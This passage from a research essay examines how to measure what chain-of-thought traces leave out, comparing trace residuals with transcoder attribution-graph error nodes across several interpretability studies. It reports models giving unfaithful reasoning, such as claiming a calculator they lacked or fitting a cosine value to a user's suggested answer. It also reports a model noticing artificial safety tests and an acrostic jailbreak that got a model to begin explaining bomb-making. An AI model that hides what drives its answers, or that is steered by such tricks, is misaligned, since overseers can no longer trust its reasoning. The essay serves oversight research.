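A residual measures how much an account leaves out, but an auditor often cares more about what was left out. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The features carry 97 percent of the influence on the model's decision, and most of that comes from the applicant's qualifications. The other 3 percent starts at error nodes and depends on what the applicant's name suggests about ethnicity. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to understand that 3 percent, which could determine who gets an interview in a close case.

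This kind of influence is a realistic concern. Zaman and Srivastava cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who reduced racial and gender bias in language models' hiring decisions by removing demographic information from the models' internal representations. Zaman and Srivastava note that researchers can find and test such influences even if the traces don't describe them.

A large residual can be harmless, for example if the error nodes mostly affect whether the model writes "B" or "(B)" and an auditor only wants to know which option it picks. But in the malware example, the error nodes on the scrambled words contained whatever led the model to refuse, and that graph could have the same error share as the harmless one.

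Shares also depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts contribute independently of one another. They don't endorse it, but dividing an effect into percentages requires some such assumption. If the name matters only for applicants with average qualifications, its influence doesn't have a fixed size, and averaging over all applicants could make it look negligible.

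The best remedy is to measure a narrower effect. The auditor can change only the name on the application and measure how much of the resulting change in the decision the features do not carry. If the error nodes carry all of this change, the residual is 100 percent, even though they account for only 3 percent of the total influence. Researchers do the same for traces when they measure the effect of the professor's line instead of the whole prompt.

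But the auditor must first suspect the name. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that existing methods can test factors researchers specify in advance but struggle to reveal information the model doesn't put into words. A low overall residual doesn't solve this problem, because the missing cause may be in the small part left unexplained.

### Tests that change the mechanism

Researchers usually have to interfere with a model to find out what information a set of its variables carries, and this may change how the model works. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Schrödinger's CoT* using three-digit addition. They wrote 256 traces in the usual style of the open model gpt-oss-20b. For example, the trace for 111 + 435 adds 400 to 111 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546.

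In one test, the researchers changed the second addition from 511 + 30 to 611 + 30. If the model relied on that number, it should have continued with 641. It followed the altered number in only 21.1 percent of runs, which suggests that the written number usually doesn't matter much.

The researchers then repeated the test with attention patterns fixed to those from unaltered runs on other problems. The model now followed the altered number in 73.3 percent of runs. With patterns copied from altered runs, it did so in only 14.7 percent, so fixing the patterns does not by itself explain the increase. The model seems to detect that the altered number is wrong and then get its information from elsewhere.

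If we define the residual as the share of runs in which the model did not follow the altered number, it is 79 percent in the first test and 27 percent in the second. The second figure is probably closer to what happens in an unaltered trace, because the second test uses the attention patterns of ordinary runs. But this result comes from one step in a simple task, and Kang and colleagues found similar but mostly weaker patterns at only a few other steps.

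They also let the model continue freely after an alteration and read 60 of the resulting traces. In 44 of them, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In another 14, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, either by inventing an extra step that made the wrong number fit or by ignoring what it had written. In the other 2, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. The original traces contained no error, so these responses don't show how the model would have used its trace without the alteration.

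Attribution graphs freeze attention, much as Kang and colleagues' second test does. Researchers who edit a trace usually let the attention patterns change, as in the first test. A trace could therefore have a much larger residual than a replacement model only because researchers treated attention differently.

The resampling method in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids altered text because the model always continues from something it wrote itself. But like the single removals described earlier, it can miss a step the model used if another route would have led to the same answer. No test is neutral, so researchers have to state which one they used.

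### What has to accompany the number

Despite these objections, a residual can be defined more narrowly as the share of a specified effect that a named set of variables does not carry. Its value depends on the output, intervention, baseline and level of detail chosen, so a model does not have a single residual.

The choice of output matters because some outputs may need much more of the model's computation than others. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a model's computational graph, at a given size, that best approximates the model's full output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. That part could therefore have a low residual for those tokens and a higher one for the full probability distribution.

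Choosing a baseline includes deciding what to divide by and when to average. A post on LessWrong, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, examines a circuit for completing sentences with the right one of two names. The score divides the right name's lead over the wrong one with only the circuit active by its lead in the full model. Suppose the lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and 2 and 1 with only the circuit. Dividing the average leads gives 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 100 percent, which average 75 percent. The residual is therefore 40 percent by the first method and 25 percent by the second, for the same circuit and prompts. The post reports that this choice made a substantial difference in practice, and that prompts with the names in one order scored consistently higher than those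 with the order reversed.

Researchers can use the same output, intervention and baseline for a trace and a replacement model, but they can't make words and features equally detailed. Adding detail tends to lower the residual, so a replacement model with hundreds of active features per token might account for more of an effect than a short trace just because it is more detailed.

The invented figures of 62.5 and 25 percent from the seasons example are the same kind of quantity because both are shares of the hint's effect on the probability of B, measured by removing the hint's influence from the text while holding one set of variables fixed. The published figures for hint acknowledgment and graph errors don't meet these conditions, so converting their units wouldn't make them comparable.

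## Applying both measures to the same reasoning trace

The seasons example used invented figures to make the two residuals comparable. Getting real figures requires examining a model's internal computation while it reasons in text. Several studies have done part of this, with different aims.

### Three maths problems

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its attribution graphs on three maths problems. One problem involved the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that the model got its answer by finding the square root of 64, which matched its written steps.

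The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one of them, it claimed to use a calculator, although it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph and think the model guessed. But they can't rule out a calculation that the graph missed, such as one that favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

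In the last problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 0.8 to get 4, and it wrote 0.8. The graph for the "8" led back to the user's 4 and to the 5, through features for dividing by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model moved away from 0.8. When they varied the suggested answer, the model consistently ended at the user's suggestion on the cosine problem, but it always reached the correct answer on the square root problem, sometimes after second-guessing itself.

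A bypass test could easily miss that the trace gives a false impression of where the cosine value, 0.8, came from. If researchers kept the trace and deleted the user's suggestion, the model would probably still answer 4, because the trace contains 0.8 and 0.8 × 5 is 4. The bypass share would then be close to zero. A graph for the final 4 might not show the hint's influence either, since the hint appears only in a graph for the earlier 0.8 token.

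Three cases are too few to show how often any of this happens. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about the result before they drew the graphs, which an auditor often wouldn't have. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

### Graphs that predict mistakes

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs on a far larger scale, but to detect incorrect steps rather than unfaithful ones. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, with 128 active at a time. They had the model solve problems step by step.

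For every step, they built a graph at the step's last token and pruned it to the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. They then summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

| Task | Incorrect steps | Score, best other method | Score, graph classifier | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
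|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 | 37% |
| GSM8K word problems | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 | 80% |

The score is the percentage of cases where a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50. The improvement on arithmetic is large, but most flagged steps would still be correct because errors are rare. About 12 of every 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, and to catch 11 of them, the classifier would also flag about 366 correct steps.

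The classifier learned mostly task-specific patterns. After training on arithmetic expressions, it scored only 57.0 on the word problems, below the best other method. A detector trained on one kind of hint might fail on another kind for the same reason.

It is also unclear how far these graphs describe the step itself. A graph drawn at the last token of a finished step explains what the model writes next, so part of the signal may be the effect on the model of a mistake it has already made. When Zhao and colleagues also drew the graph just before each step, the arithmetic score fell to 86.0, still well above the other methods, and the score on word problems hardly changed. Some of the signal is therefore present before the mistake.

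Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct errors in two examples. In the first, the model was asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. They found a multiplication feature that was unusually active in the last layer and set it to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. In the second example, they strengthened a multiplication feature instead. These results are good evidence that the features mattered in those two cases, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a general method of repair.

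Correctness is a poor proxy for faithfulness. If a model miscalculates and then uses the wrong number, the step it wrote is faithful but incorrect. A model can also write a correct derivation after choosing its answer for some other reason.

The classifier's inputs included the total and average influence of error nodes, which represent the unexplained part of the computation. The paper lists these inputs in an appendix, although its main text names only input tokens, features and outputs as nodes. Removing the group of inputs that contains the error-node influence lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 88.3. That group also includes feature activations and a count of features by layer, so the test can't show whether a large error share is itself a sign of a mistake. Finding out would require little more than repeating the test with only the error-node influence removed.

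### A distance between two accounts

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) present CIE-Scorer, a method for detecting unfaithful traces, in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They reason that a faithful trace should resemble the computation behind it, so a large enough difference between the two should indicate that the trace is unfaithful.

Drawing graphs for every token takes a lot of memory, so the method first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It discards the tokens that the model was most certain about. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence and measures two changes. One is the change in the sentence's meaning, M, according to a separate language model. The other is the change in what the model predicts next, P, measured as a KL divergence. The token's importance is

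importance = (λM + (1 − λ)P) × (1 + βH)

where H is the model's uncertainty about the token, and λ and β are constants that the researchers choose. The method rescales H and the first bracket to run from 0 to 1 before it multiplies them.

Next, it traces a graph back from the last selected token in each sentence, and a small neural network compresses each graph into a vector. These vectors form the internal account. For the external account, the method averages the model's hidden states at layer 15 over each sentence, and a second small network makes the two kinds of vector comparable. It links the sentences within each account by their order and similarity, then looks for the matching between the two accounts with the lowest cost:

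cost = α × (squared difference in links) + (1 − α) × (squared difference in vectors)

The distance is the lowest cost. Training reduces it for traces labelled faithful and raises it above a fixed margin for traces labelled unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces labeled by human annotators. For three of the methods, the table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traces classified correctly.

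| Dataset | Language-model judge | Zhao and colleagues' method | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 52.9% | Out of memory | 69.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 61.1% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 73.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 70.2% | Out of memory | 78.0% |

CIE-Scorer was the most accurate method on every dataset, including against tests that cut or alter the trace, but its lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper claims an improvement of 5.4 percentage points on AQuA, but its results show a lead of only 3.3 points over the judge. The methods may also have been tested on different traces. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of every method that doesn't use graphs is consistent with a set of 90 traces, but CIE-Scorer's 78.0 percent is not possible with 90. If CIE-Scorer's test set had about 100 traces, a lead of 3.3 points could easily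 be due to chance.

The labels are a bigger problem because the annotators couldn't see inside the model. They read the traces for signs such as an argument made up to fit a predetermined answer. A detector trained on their labels learns to predict their judgements from internal activity, and it may do this very well without detecting the cases they missed.

The "external" account is also made of hidden states, so the method compares two summaries of the model's internal activity rather than comparing the computation with the words. The distance between them can't serve as a residual because it is a classifier's score, which training shapes to fit the labels. A distance twice as large therefore doesn't mean that the trace leaves out twice as much.

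The graphs seem to omit two parts of the computation. Shen and colleagues limit the source features to the selected tokens of each sentence, so a path from a feature on the professor's line would apparently not appear. They also describe the graphs as consisting of input, feature and output nodes, and don't mention error nodes. If their code follows this description, CIE-Scorer makes its comparisons without whatever the transcoder missed. It could then detect a hint that worked through the transcoder's errors only from the hint's side effects.

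### Judged and measured importance

The usefulness of the annotators' labels depends partly on whether anyone can tell from the text what a step did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this for maths problems by scoring how well judges identify the consequential steps. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve. Perfect identification scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.02 because only about 2 percent of steps were consequential. Noise in the measurements limits the score that even a perfect judge could achieve.

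The best language model without special training reached about one ninth of this limit. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with a wrong final answer, where the limit was about 0.6, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with a correct answer, where the limit was 0.51 to 0.64. This difference may be partly because many wrong answers first appear in the step that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. People might do better than these language-model judges, but the results are a reason to be cautious about labels based on reading.

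The same paper comes close to applying two measures to one hinted question. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong. A hint suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. The model agreed with this view 37 percent of the time without the hint and 95 percent of the time with it. When the researchers had the model continue from each step, they found at least one consequential step in 58 percent of traces without the hint and 15 percent of traces with it. The pattern held for the questions on which the model had originally disagreed with the hint.

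The hint had apparently settled most answers before the model wrote its first step, and even steps that mentioned the hint usually made no difference. The experiment doesn't show that the hint bypassed the trace, because the model wrote every new continuation with the hint still in its prompt. If the hint reliably led the model to write some argument for the author, and that argument then produced the answer, the probability of that answer would also be close to 1 from the start. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the prompt while keeping the trace.

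### Words the model doesn't write

The *Jacobian lens* is another way, besides attribution graphs, to look for an unmentioned hint. It translates the model's internal state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, introduced the method.

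For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream affects the stream after the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ. For an internal state h, the lens then gives each word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over many prompts separates words the model is generally ready to use from words that matter only in one context.

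When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test as artificial. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the part of the model's activity that combines a few of these word directions at a time. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

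In a hint test, the lens could show "professor" or "B" at a point in the trace where the text discusses only the Earth's orbit. It needs no transcoder, so it has no error nodes. But it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A concept it shows may also not have affected the answer. Researchers can test this by swapping two concepts in the model's internal state and checking whether its behaviour changes. The lens would be a useful second check on features, though it has no built-in estimate of what it misses.

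### One set of cases

None of these studies combines acknowledgment labels, mediation effects and error shares for the same hinted answers. Doing so would require an open reasoning model with transcoders. One candidate is gpt-oss-20b, because the circuit-tracer library covers its model family. Researchers would first have to check how well the transcoders work on long reasoning traces.

If the comparison prompt omits the professor's line, every later token moves, and internal states become hard to compare position by position. It would be easier to change only the letter, so that the professor favours B in one prompt and D in the other. The experiment would then measure the effect of the professor's choice, not the effect of mentioning a professor.

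Researchers would sample many traces with each prompt and keep every question, including those where the answer didn't change. Several judges would record separately whether each trace mentions the professor and whether it states that his opinion influenced the answer, because the two standards give very different rates. Researchers would then combine each prompt with each trace to calculate the direct effect, the indirect effect and the interaction.

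The direct effect is the easiest to follow inside the model, because the trace stays the same and all the tokens line up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of B is 0.90, and that changing the professor's letter to D while keeping the trace lowers it to 0.50. Researchers then repeat the change but hold the features' contributions at their values from the first run, and the probability falls only to 0.80. This remaining drop of 0.10 is the 25 percent of the direct effect that doesn't pass through the features. If the researchers also hold the error terms fixed and the probability falls only to 0.88, then 0.08 of the effect passed through the errors and the other 0.02 through the attention layers alone. These numbers all describe the same effect, so researchers could compare them with the trace's own residual.

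A table built from an attribution graph for the final answer would total the influence by position and kind. The professor's line should have its own row, separate from the question and the options, because using those is a legitimate part of answering. The graph would suggest which features to examine, and suppressing them in the original model would test whether they affected the answer.

For the indirect effect, researchers need to find where the hint entered the text. Looking for steps that change the probability of the answer would often fail, since most of the hinted traces in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* had none. Instead, after each sentence, researchers could change the letter in the professor's hint and have the model continue. Once the model answers B whatever the letter, its answer depends on the text rather than directly on the hint. Researchers should make a separate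 graph for the first sentence after which this happens.

### What the cases could look like

Suppose a trace never mentions the professor, but changing his letter changes the answer, and most of this effect runs through features that researchers can name. The trace then has a large residual, while the replacement model has a small one. Someone with access to the model's internals could find an influence that someone monitoring only the text would miss. The cosine problem is similar, because the graph connected the 0.8 to the user's suggestion. If most hinted answers turned out this way, transcoders would be a useful supplement to reading the trace.

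In another case, the trace also doesn't mention the hint, but the hint's effect remains when researchers hold the features fixed and largely disappears when they also hold the error terms fixed. The influence is then missing from both the trace and the features. This would be the most worrying result for an auditor, particularly if it was common for unusual hints. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of the scrambled malware request shows that error nodes can contain something this important. The ordinary scores couldn't reveal that both accounts miss the same influence, since computation unrelated to the hint could produce the same error share.

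A trace may also acknowledge the professor without the acknowledgment affecting the answer. The model may answer B whichever letter the professor favours, in which case a sentence such as "the professor's view supports B" exaggerates his role. Published acknowledgment rates exclude most such cases because they count only answers that changed. Or the professor's opinion may affect the answer, but deleting the sentence about it changes nothing because the model reads the opinion directly from the prompt. That sentence still reports the influence accurately, so a monitor could rely on it as a warning, but editing it would not correct the answer.

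Finally, the trace might state that the model will defer to the professor and choose B, and the model might still answer B after researchers change the letter in the prompt. If deleting that statement then changed the answer, the statement would both disclose the professor's influence and carry it to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe a real case of text carrying information this way, though it involves no hint. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word without detecting that the request was harmful. Features for harmful requests became strongly active only after the model had written that it would explain how to make a bomb, and they then contributed to its refusal.

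Many real cases would fit none of these descriptions. The argument about the Earth's elliptical orbit doesn't mention the professor but may still carry his full influence. Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest that this happens in some traces. In a graph for the final B, that influence would start at the words of the trace and look harmless. An effect can also be split among several routes, so researchers should report each route's share in each case instead of sorting cases into types.

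### Length, attention and chance

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Zhao and colleagues' method ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Those traces came from a model that isn't specialised for reasoning. CIE-Scorer's token selection roughly halved peak memory, but partly by leaving out possible sources of influence. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Reasoning traces in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* often had hundreds of steps, and sampling 50 continuations from each step of a 600-step trace would require 30,000 continuations for one question. Researchers could test every twentieth sentence first, then search more closely where the result changes.

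Freezing attention can change the result of an intervention as well as limit it. In the example with the hidden word, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features for new sentences. With attention patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. With attention free to change, it kept complying. The features therefore seem to affect only the wording of the refusal when attention is frozen, but seem necessary for the refusal itself when attention can change. The joint experiment would have to run each intervention both ways and count the difference as a separate part of the effect.

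A graph also covers only one sampled trace, while the effect of a hint is averaged over many. If the model answers B in 30 percent of runs when the professor favours D, then when he favours B, it would have given some of its B answers anyway, and a graph of a single run can't show which ones. Researchers would need graphs for several randomly chosen traces per question. If they drew graphs only for traces that looked suspicious, or only where the transcoder worked well, the shares would depend as much on that selection as on the model.
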